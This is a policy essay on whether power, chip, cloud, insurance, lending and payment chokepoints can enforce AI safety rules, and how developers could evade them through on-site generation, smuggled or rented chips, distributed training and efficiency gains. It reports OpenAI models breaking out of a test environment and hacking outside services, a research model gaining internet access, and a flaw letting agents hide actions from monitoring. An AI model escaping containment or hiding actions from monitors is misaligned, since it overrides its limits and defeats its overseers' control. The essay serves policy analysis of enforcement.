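All of these powers depend on a developer being unable to get elsewhere what the authorities withhold. Supporters and critics disagree about whether it could. Some ways around the controls are legal, such as building a private power station, and others are crimes, such as buying smuggled chips. All of them require money or time, so the important question is how much computing a developer could still get, and how soon.

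### Power stations on site

A developer that generates all its own electricity needs no connection agreement, so it escapes any AI conditions in one. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* counts 59 American data centres that plan to generate power on site, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States. But only about 2 gigawatts was running in mid-2026, three-quarters of it at xAI's two Colossus sites. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power is running worldwide and 114 gigawatts is planned.

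Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, puts the American pipeline at 189 gigawatts, partly because she also counts separate power plants dedicated to data centres. About 16.9 gigawatts of that is under construction. Much of the rest may never run, since about 30% of proposed American gas-fired projects have historically reached operation, according to Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas-fired power projects*. At that rate, 27 of Thomas's 90 gigawatts would reach operation. He expects about 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 a year later.

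Blocking grid connections can push developers to build their own power plants, as in Ohio. The utility AEP Ohio stopped making agreements with new data centres in March 2023 and resumed in July 2025 on stricter terms. Ohio now has more on-site data-centre generation under construction than any other state, which Thomas attributes partly to the utility's inability to keep up. A 2025 state law also lets officials approve such plants within 45 days, without a public hearing.

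Private power stations still need permits, fuel and machinery. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply a 2.45-gigawatt plant at Project Jupiter, the Oracle and OpenAI campus, which will probably miss its 2027 opening date. In New Jersey, the computing company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant. It has promised Microsoft computing capacity in nine instalments, and seven depend on that plant.

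More than 80% of announced on-site generation would burn natural gas, according to S&P Global, so most projects will need a pipeline. By Thomas's count, five manufacturers supply 94% of the generating equipment that regulators have permitted so far. Buyers of the largest turbines may wait until the 2030s. Developers have therefore ordered smaller engines, rebuilt Boeing 747 engines and $1.25 billion of turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a generator.

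A developer that leaves the grid still depends on an air-quality regulator, a pipeline company and an equipment maker. A government could impose AI conditions through them instead, but it would have to act quickly. At the first Colossus site, xAI brought in mobile generators and had its first chips running about four months after work began.

### Moving to a more lenient place

Within the United States, a developer can often avoid a local moratorium by choosing another site. Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reports moratoriums in 127 American jurisdictions besides New York State, but the country has more than 3,000 counties. In Wyoming, some developers build in existing industrial parks to avoid an 18-month state review.

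Moving abroad is slower if the developer has to build a data centre there. It would still need chips that US export rules cover, and a host government willing not to interfere. Under an agreement like the one Heim and colleagues propose, the remaining hosts would mostly be countries that struggle to buy the best chips. Without such an agreement, the developer could choose among the countries that did well in the Carnegie model, such as the United Arab Emirates and Finland.

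### Smuggled and rented chips

China's illegal chip imports give a rough idea of how many chips people can obtain against a government's wishes. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

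Epoch AI estimated the total number of diverted chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these come from one case, in which prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. After adjusting for undetected cases and allegations that may be wrong, Epoch got about 530,000. It then multiplied the likely number of Chinese sellers by their likely sales and got about 700,000. The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about hidden trade. Epoch thinks investigators might have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the diverted chips.

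Other evidence points to a large trade. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 Chinese online listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although it considers the data unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025, in which China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion.

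By the earlier estimate, 60,000 H100s could complete a very large training run in 90 days, and smugglers have moved eleven times that number. But those chips are spread among many buyers. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and an order of about 2,400 was large enough for Nvidia to send staff to inspect the installation. Selling smuggled chips is also legal inside China, so buyers there don't have to hide from their own government, as a developer with a secret cluster in Texas would. The smuggling figures therefore show that export controls let many chips through, but not that anyone could run a secret frontier data centre in a country that was looking for it.

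Smuggling could also grow. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so smugglers who kept the same share of the market would move far more computing power each year.

A developer that rents chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them across a border. Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out machines abroad that Chinese companies rent, which was generally lawful until November's export rule. To avoid notice, a developer could rent a few hundred chips from each of many providers. Capacity is plentiful. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counted 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide and found that the largest site held less than 2% of them. But the developer would have to train one model on machines spread across many buildings.

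### One training run on many sites

During training, a developer repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each group of chips works on different data, and the groups must then combine their adjustments. In ordinary training the groups do this after every batch of data, so developers put the chips close together and join them with very fast links.

A large company can extend those links over long distances. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what it would cost to build the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Nvidia has tested a similar method with two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

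A rich company could therefore easily avoid a rule based on the megawatts used at each site. Legislators could instead base the rule on the total computation used in a training run. The sites in Epoch's design would still be visible, since each would draw at least 300 megawatts and the company would need permits to bury the cable between them.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this arrangement from training in which many people pool their machines over the internet with nobody in charge. At a typical home upload speed, sharing the adjustments after every batch would stretch the training of a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, to about 5,000 years. To avoid this delay, researchers let each participant train alone for many steps and then send a compressed summary.

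Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used this method to train a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join. The participants took 30 steps between exchanges and compressed what they sent by a factor of more than 146. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 of similar size, a model from 2023. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about:

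6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations according to Epoch AI, or roughly a thousand times as many. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces an internet-based run with 100 billion parameters, but a larger model wasn't necessarily trained with more computation. Macrocosmos also points out that a Covenant participant's chips cost about $50 an hour, so few people could take part.

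The gap is closing because the largest internet-based runs have grown about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs, according to Epoch AI's December 2025 study. If both trends held, internet-based runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch doubts they will do so this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

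Spreading the work out also wastes some of it. Going from one group of machines to eight costs as much performance as losing a third of the computing, and Epoch's rough extrapolation to 10,000 groups is a sixfold increase in the computation needed. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) trained a small model on three supercomputers and got a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for the same training in one place. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text, so lower is better.)

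Even the Covenant run had a chokepoint, because participants exchanged their updates through storage rented from one company, Cloudflare. They could have switched suppliers, but that would have taken some effort. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests limiting the memory of any cluster that inspectors don't monitor, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that distributed training produces. Barnett admits that a competent adversary might disguise this traffic.

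### The same ability with less power

A developer can also get under a size limit by waiting. As training methods improve, the same ability takes less computing, and so less electricity. If it takes 100 megawatts today and efficiency improves g-fold each year, then after t years it takes:

100 MW ÷ gᵗ

The next table compares this with the power of the largest cluster. Epoch AI has projected that training clusters will reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. To reach that from New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts, power would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year.

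| Years from now | Fixed ability, efficiency up threefold a year | Fixed ability, efficiency up sixfold a year | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 MW | 100 MW | about 1,000 MW |
| 1 | 33 MW | 17 MW | about 1,800 MW |
| 2 | 11 MW | 3 MW | about 3,200 MW |
| 3 | 4 MW | 0.5 MW | about 5,700 MW |

These figures assume the same chips and training time, and better chips would further lower the figures in the first two columns. A limit of 20 megawatts, the figure in the Sanders bill, would cover the largest cluster in every row. But the power needed to train a model of the fixed ability would fall below that limit after about 18 months at the threefold rate, or 11 months at the sixfold rate.

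Larger data centres have much the same effect even without better software. GPT-4's training run was at the frontier in 2023. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete about 70 runs of that size in the time the original took, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

Whether this ruins a threshold depends on what the threshold is for. If regulators want to examine each new generation of models before anyone else has something similar, a fixed limit can work for years. If they want to keep a particular ability out of circulation, such as help with making a biological weapon, the limit only delays its spread, though a two-year delay might be enough to prepare some defences.

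Regulators could also keep lowering the limit, but 3 megawatts is enough to run only about 1,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, based on the earlier power figures. A limit that low would cover many companies that pose no unusual danger. Barnett also proposes restricting some AI research to slow the improvement itself, which would be much more intrusive than inspecting data centres.

Nobody knows the rate of improvement with much confidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold, but bases this on the falling price of running models rather than training them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models of similar ability and finds improvements of twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, though it calls the method unreliable. Epoch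 AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold and advises against trusting any exact number.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate that bears directly on evasion. It measures how quickly later developers reproduce an ability that others have already reached, as a developer waiting below a threshold would. At 60× per year, the ability that first needed 100 megawatts would need 28 kilowatts, or about ten chips, after two years. Some of this catching up may come from training new models on the output of stronger ones, which requires the stronger models to be available.

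*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, gives reason to expect smaller gains for small developers. An earlier study put the total improvement from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small amounts of computing and surveyed the others, they could account for less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Much of the rest seems to come from two changes that help mainly at large scale: a new network design, the transformer, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. At 1.5-fold a year, an ability that first required 100 megawatts would still require 44 megawatts two years later. That rate may be too low for a developer with 44 megawatts, which would have much more computing than Gundlach and colleagues had in mind.

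### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China banned cryptocurrency mining in June 2021. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) tracked the hashrate, the combined speed of the world's Bitcoin-mining machines. The hashrate fell to 57 exahashes (billion billion calculations) a second on 27 June, but was back to 194 by 21 December, close to its level before the ban, as miners moved their machines abroad. US capacity rose from 43 to 71 exahashes a second between August and January.

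China's reported share of mining fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many miners had kept operating while disguising their location, then became less careful. The researchers describe off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites as the main ways to avoid detection.

The exact shares are doubtful because the researchers located miners using data from mining pools (groups of miners that share their earnings), and a miner can make a machine in Sichuan appear to be in Ireland. The data put about 2% of world mining in Ireland, though the researchers knew of no significant mining there.

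An AI company could move abroad as cryptocurrency miners did, but hiding would be harder. A mining machine can earn money alone in a shed with a slow internet connection, while a frontier training run needs many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Running a finished model is more like mining, because separate copies can run in different places.

The ban also gave miners no way to comply and stay in business, so anyone who wanted to continue had to leave or hide. A developer that could keep its data centre by passing a safety audit would have less reason to do either.

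### The oil price cap

The price cap on Russian oil tested insurance as a lever. From December 2022, the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia allowed their companies to ship or insure Russian crude only if the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. The mutual insurers that together cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage are mostly based in those countries, and ports commonly demand proof of cover. Unlike an embargo, the cap let shippers carry Russian crude and keep their insurance if they respected the price limit.

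Russia and its traders responded by building a "shadow fleet" of several hundred ageing tankers with obscure owners. Russian and little-known foreign companies insured many of them, and India, a major buyer, approved several Russian insurers for ships calling at its ports. By 2024 most of Russia's seaborne crude travelled without mainstream Western insurance. Western insurers often couldn't tell whether a cargo met the cap, because they weren't party to the sale and relied on their clients' signed statements.

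The cap still cost Russia money, because a large fleet of old tankers is expensive and oil buyers demanded discounts. Western governments later sanctioned hundreds of individual ships, and in September 2025 the EU and Britain lowered the cap to $47.60 a barrel.

A country that wanted to protect an AI developer could insure it, as Russia insured tankers. An insurer of AI models would also depend on information from its client, at least until it had its own inspectors. Developers who left the ordinary insurance market would escape its inspections, much as Russian oil moved onto older and less closely inspected ships.

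A developer cut off from chips would find evasion harder than Russia did, because Russia could buy old tankers on the open market and the developer would find no comparable supply of second-hand frontier machines. But insurance would be a weaker lever against data centres than against tankers. A tanker without acceptable insurance may be unable to enter a port, while a data centre without liability insurance can keep running unless a law forbids it.

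### Agents that need only two servers

Controls on large data centres are least effective against an agent whose operator already has a model. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The leading open models, which anyone can download, take up about a terabyte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold such a model. Two standard eight-chip servers would hold it with some memory left over for running it. By the factors used earlier, those 16 chips would draw about 27 kilowatts including cooling, about as much as nine electric kettles.

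The November export rule allows nearly 50 times as many chips without a licence. Heim and colleagues' proposed checks wouldn't cover a customer this small, and a utility would see nothing unusual either.

An operator who doesn't want to rent machines in their own name may hijack someone else's. Criminals already mine cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud accounts, and the owner may learn of it only from the bill. Agents could run the same way, but their operator might lose the machines at any moment, and taking over more of them would make the operator easier to notice.

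Barnett concludes that governments should stop developers from training catastrophically dangerous models. Once such a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone, and governments would have to monitor even small clusters. This advice doesn't help with models already in circulation. If the booking agent used a downloaded model on two rented servers, only the company renting out the servers could switch the agent off, and the company would first have to find out what its customer was doing.

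## Will those who hold the levers use them?

Even if the company renting out those two servers discovered what its customer was doing, it would lose income by switching the agent off. Utilities, states, lenders and cloud companies face the same choice on a larger scale. Most of them earn more when AI companies build more, and a utility usually has no legal right to refuse a customer it distrusts.

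### The duty to serve

An American utility's duty to serve requires it to connect customers in its territory and keep supplying them. *Utilities' Duty to Serve in an Era of End-Use Electrification* (Jermyn and Zimmerman, 2025) traces the duty to English law on mills and ferries. Mills and ferries cost so much to build that competition was often impractical, and a sole owner could overcharge people or turn them away. Judges therefore made the owner serve anyone who asked. American courts later applied the rule to railways, which had been giving Standard Oil lower rates than other shippers, and to utilities.

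Every state now has a statute on the duty to serve. The duty has limits, but a utility must generally agree to any reasonable request for a connection, even an unprofitable one. State laws also forbid undue discrimination between customers. A utility may charge a factory and a house different rates because they differ in ways that matter to the service, but two 200-megawatt data centres with the same pattern of use cost about the same to supply, even if only one of the developers tests its models.

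A utility that refused a developer over AI safety would therefore probably lose if the developer complained to the state regulator. The usual grounds for refusal are unpaid bills, dangerous wiring and a lack of capacity. Virginia widened the capacity ground in 2026 by letting utilities delay service to keep the grid reliable, according to Compute Law Blog. A utility could ask its regulator to approve an AI safety condition, but the regulator has only the powers that the legislature gave it. Some states let customers choose among competing electricity suppliers, and those suppliers can generally choose their customers too, according to CoBank, a lender to rural electric cooperatives. A developer rejected by one supplier could go to another or use the utility's default service.

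Congress dealt with a similar problem when illegal bookmakers relied on telephones, because phone companies also had to serve the public. Since 1961 the Wire Act has required a phone company to cut off a line once a law-enforcement agency notifies it in writing that someone is using the line for illegal gambling information. The company isn't liable for complying, and the customer can challenge the decision. A similar law for AI would require a utility to act whether or not it wanted to, without having to judge a model itself.

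### What utilities and states gain from data centres

In most states, regulators set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs plus a return on its investment. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a power plant and lines for a data centre, half of it shareholders' money, and the regulator allows a 10% return on that half. The shareholders earn about $50 million in the first year, and they earn nothing if the utility turns the data centre away.

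Wiseman and McHale say in *Governing the Energy Bottleneck* (2026) that the utility profit model motivates some utilities to build for large customers, but that economists disagree about how widespread the effect is. Georgia Power expected about 80% of its new demand to come from data centres. Martucci reports that the profit model complicates even efforts to weed out speculative projects, a much less ambitious goal than AI safety. According to Harvard ELI's *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), outsiders struggle to see what utilities have promised because utilities ask regulators to keep their data-centre contracts confidential.

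States compete for the same projects by offering tax breaks. Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend the state's tax exemption for data centres for two years, but the governor vetoed the bill. A Colorado bill proposed new incentives in 2026, according to EPRI, an electricity research institute. Other countries compete too. Britain, for example, has created AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning permission and power.

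A state that competes this way has a reason to avoid rules its neighbours don't have, but how strong a reason depends on what the rule costs. If a safety audit cost $5 million a year, the total for a 100-megawatt site would be $60 million over twelve years. By the Carnegie estimates, typical state tax incentives for that site are worth $338 million, so few developers would give up a good site over the audit alone.

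States could use the tax break itself as the lever, since they have no duty to offer one. Some already make data-centre incentives depend on measurable benefits to local communities and electricity customers, according to ACEEE, an energy-efficiency group. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends that states also demand proof of a net economic benefit. A state could add a safety audit to these conditions without changing utility law.

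Politicians will take on the industry when voters are angry enough. Two Georgia utility commissioners lost their seats in November 2025, apparently over high electricity bills. Similar complaints, not concerns about AI safety, prompted the state moratoria of 2026.

### Federal policy

The federal government mostly wants data centres built faster. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them. Wiseman and McHale report that the Energy Department has stopped coal plants from retiring, citing AI's need for power, and that the government has reached an $80 billion deal with Westinghouse to build nuclear reactors.

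The department is also pushing for national rules on connecting data centres to the grid, which might bypass state regulators, according to CoBank's *Duty to serve*. Such rules would weaken any state that wanted to attach its own AI conditions, but they would also give a future administration one place to attach conditions for the whole country.

Another order, in December 2025, told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override many of them. The proposed law would spare state rules on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. States might therefore keep the power to regulate data centres even if they lost the power to regulate models. But a state that used a building permit to enforce a rule about models would invite a legal dispute over whether the rule counted as infrastructure regulation or AI regulation.

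Federal regulators can still refuse requests from large companies. In 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission blocked a plan for Amazon to take more power directly from a nuclear plant. It could do so because the case fell under its existing authority over electricity, but that authority would not cover an AI-safety case.

### When a cutoff costs too much

In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told Reuters that a fall in share prices needn't spread through the financial system, because companies had paid for AI investment mainly with equity instead of loans. A year later the IMF was warning against complacency, Realtid's *IMF* reports. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, had increased their share of the world's investment-grade bond sales from less than 1% in 2024 to 10%, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI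 slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, also became more worried. In January, its *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate. By June, BIS was comparing the AI boom with earlier investment booms that had ended in recessions, Fortune (2026) reports. It had also found "shadow borrowing", in which separate companies hold debts that effectively belong to the hyperscalers. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* says these arrangements tie the hyperscalers more closely to private lenders and insurers, and that banks provide some of the funding.

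In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The hyperscalers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, and the wider AI sector was borrowing more than the British government. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank also thought share prices looked "stretched" even after recent falls.

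In a "circular" deal, for example, a chip maker invests in a developer that promises to buy its chips. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If a regulator shut down one of the developers, its suppliers would have to lower their revenue forecasts. Their shares would probably fall, and their debts would look riskier. Investors who had borrowed to buy the shares might have to sell, as the hedge fund Situational Awareness did in July after losses on its AI investments.

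These warnings bear on whether anyone would carry out a threat, although none of the institutions was writing about AI enforcement. In an invented example, a bank has lent $2 billion to a data centre with a careless tenant. If the bank declares a default, it has a 25% chance of losing half the loan, because the building may stand empty. If it does nothing, it has a 1% chance of the same loss, because the tenant may cause a disaster and go bankrupt.

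| The bank's choice | Chance of losing $1 billion | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a default | 25% | $250 million |
| Do nothing | 1% | $10 million |

The bank does nothing. Its accounts don't include harm to other people, so on these figures it would act only if it thought a ruinous accident was more than 25% likely.

A government cares about harm to other people, but it also has to consider jobs, pensions and tax revenue. An order closing Anthropic for good would put most of its $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments in doubt, so investors might reasonably expect the government to back down. An order delaying one model for 90 days is much more credible. Limits on borrowing, which the IMF recommends for financial stability, would also make tougher penalties more credible, because those penalties would do less damage.

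Some governments have also put money into the industry. The United States took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025. That November, the Energy Department lent $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, is an investor in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the government might guarantee some of the industry's borrowing, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout. Even without a bailout, the government would lose money on its Intel stake if demand for chips collapsed.

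### Who stopped training in August and September

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. One pause came after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). The other, in September, followed a separate incident.

| What OpenAI paused | Why | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training, including work on its Astra model | The July hacking | After two weeks, on a smaller scale |
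| A large reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | The July hacking | 28 August |
| Training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access in September | 1 October |

OpenAI chose what to stop and set the safety standard for restarting. OpenAI says it used the first pause to strengthen model isolation, monitoring and alignment training, and restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements. When it also decided to delay Astra's release because of the model's hacking abilities, it "voluntarily informed" the government, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

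Anthropic also acted on its own decision when it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The companies were still under pressure. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and any of them might sue or complain. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in its systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

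No utility, insurer, lender or outside compute provider is publicly known to have asked for or enforced any of these pauses. Such companies may have applied pressure privately, since most loan, cloud and insurance contracts are confidential. The pauses are also a weak test of whether these companies would act, because the developers stopped without being forced. A much better test would be how Oracle or a bank responded if a developer refused to stop after a serious incident.

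Developers' willingness can also change. According to Axios, Anthropic once committed to pause training powerful models if it could no longer control them, but rolled back that commitment in February.

### Making it a legal duty

Supporters of chokepoints can answer that the law can compel companies to use them, as it compelled banks to monitor their customers. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made US banks keep records, and later rules made them identify customers and report suspicious payments. The law protects banks from lawsuits over these reports, and banks that fail to file them can be fined or prosecuted. American financial firms now file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year.

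The duty changed what banks do, but authorities still seize little criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that they seize less than 1% of it worldwide, probably about 0.2%. This is a rough guess because the activity is hidden, and it doesn't count crimes that the rules deterred. Banks' reports help some investigations, but a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that a median of 4% led to a follow-up from law enforcement.

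Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested compliance more directly for their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*. Posing as consultants, they emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies and asked for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. Firms in well-known tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries such as the United States, which suggests that outside pressure on the havens had worked and that an international standard alone was not enough.

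A bank can also decide that compliance costs too much. TD Bank held down its compliance budget and for six years left 92% of its transactions by volume, worth about $18 trillion, outside its automated monitoring. In 2024 it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

Compute providers have fewer large customers to check than banks do, but each one is harder to give up. A bank can usually drop a suspicious client with little loss of income, whereas a cloud company might lose a large part of its business by dropping OpenAI. To make the company comply, the penalty for ignoring the law would have to be larger than that loss.

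Chip exports offer an early sign that a company can put a legal duty ahead of sales. In late November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had halted chip shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore, according to a headline carried by The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. That month's export rule had added licence requirements for four countries in the region, which is probably why Nvidia halted the shipments.

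Governments also have to be willing to enforce the duty. In 2012 HSBC admitted to serious failures in its anti-money-laundering controls, which had let Mexican drug cartels move hundreds of millions of dollars. It paid $1.9 billion, but the US Justice Department didn't prosecute. A congressional report later found that British officials had warned that prosecution could endanger the financial system, and that senior department officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to bring charges. An AI law whose only serious penalty was closing a developer or its main cloud provider could fail in the same way. Officials would be more likely to use smaller penalties, such as suspending one training run or fining the provider for each day it kept serving a banned customer.

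## Which lever works against which violation?

The best lever depends on the violation. To suspend one training run, an official needs a lever that can stop that run without shutting down much else. A lender can punish a missed audit months later, but it acts too slowly to stop an AI agent that is breaking into a company's network.

### Five measures

The table compares seven levers. Reach is the share of likely offenders who depend on whoever holds the lever. Speed is how soon the violation stops once the holder acts. Precision is high if the holder can single out one agent, medium if it can single out one company, and low if it can do neither. Durability is how well the lever keeps working once people try to evade it. The last column covers harm to people who broke no rule. The ratings are judgments rather than measurements and assume the holder is willing and legally able to act.

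| Lever | Reach | Speed | Precision | Durability | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | Medium | Fast | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Chip supply | Wide | Slow | Medium | High | Low |
| Electricity | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Moratorium on construction | Narrow | Slow | Low | Low | High |
| Insurance | Narrow | Slow | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Loans and investment | Medium | Slow | Medium | Low | Medium |
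| Payments | Narrow | Fast | High | Low | Low |

Controls on chip supply have the widest reach because even companies that design their own chips depend on someone else's factory to make them. Controls on rented computing don't reach companies that own their data centres, limits on electricity supply don't reach those that generate their own, and loan conditions don't reach those with enough cash to avoid borrowing. A moratorium on new data centres doesn't affect existing ones. No law requires developers to buy liability insurance, and payment firms can stop only agents that spend money.

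A compute provider can suspend a customer, and a payment firm can refuse a payment, almost at once. A power cut may take a day or more to stop the chips if the site has backup generators. Withholding chips or building permits affects only future capacity. An insurer usually has to wait for the renewal date, and a lender for a breach of contract or the next instalment.

Payment firms score highest on precision because they can block a single agent. Compute providers, chip suppliers, insurers and lenders can single out a company but usually not one of its agents. A utility generally cuts off a whole building, and a moratorium applies to every builder.

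The high durability rating for chips is the most doubtful one in the table. A rival needs years to build an advanced chip factory, but smugglers have already supplied perhaps a third of China's AI computing capacity. Rented computing and electricity rate medium. Developers need less of both each year to train a given model, and some are buying their own turbines, but frontier training will need large sites for years. Developers can escape the other levers more easily by building outside the area of a moratorium, finding another lender or going without insurance, and their agents can pay in bitcoin.

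Cutting power to a data centre might make a hospital's records unavailable. A moratorium harms careful developers as much as careless ones. Suspending the machines OpenAI rents would stop many harmless agents. Calling in a large loan could hurt suppliers and pension funds, and cancelling a developer's insurance could leave accident victims with nobody able to compensate them. Refusing to sell more chips, or blocking one agent's payments, leaves most existing services running.

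### A known developer skips its audit

In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires these audits only of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

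From 2028, these companies must hire an auditor every year to check that they have followed the law's safety rules, including their own published safety framework. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

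The Illinois law covers any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the company is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold now, but the firm cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

A missed audit is the easiest of the four violations to deal with. Everyone knows who the developer is, a missing report is easy to notice, and nobody has to stop anything within hours. But the fine is small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. By the Carnegie estimates, a 100-megawatt AI site takes in $1 million in less than four hours. Also, only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine.

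Slow levers can add to that pressure. A bank could charge a higher interest rate until the developer produced its audit. On an $8 billion loan, an extra quarter of a percentage point would cost $20 million a year. Business customers could also ask for the audit before they buy. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the law will change supplier contracts and how companies check their suppliers. Cutting off the developer's electricity would be disproportionate, since many other people would lose service over a missing report.

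### An undeclared model on a private cluster

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 60,000 H100 chips that it owns, and tells nobody. There is no outside compute provider to report the run, and if the company paid cash for the chips, there is no lender to report it either.

Illinois's law would do little to reveal the run. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement identifies the company and its offices, owners and contacts, not its training runs. Developers must publish a report on a new model only when they release it. They must also send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, but a company with something to hide could omit an assessment.

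The penalty for failing to file the statement is $1,000 a day. A year of penalties would total $365,000, which is about 80 minutes of revenue for a 100-megawatt site. A new company that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had less than $500 million in revenue wouldn't have to file.

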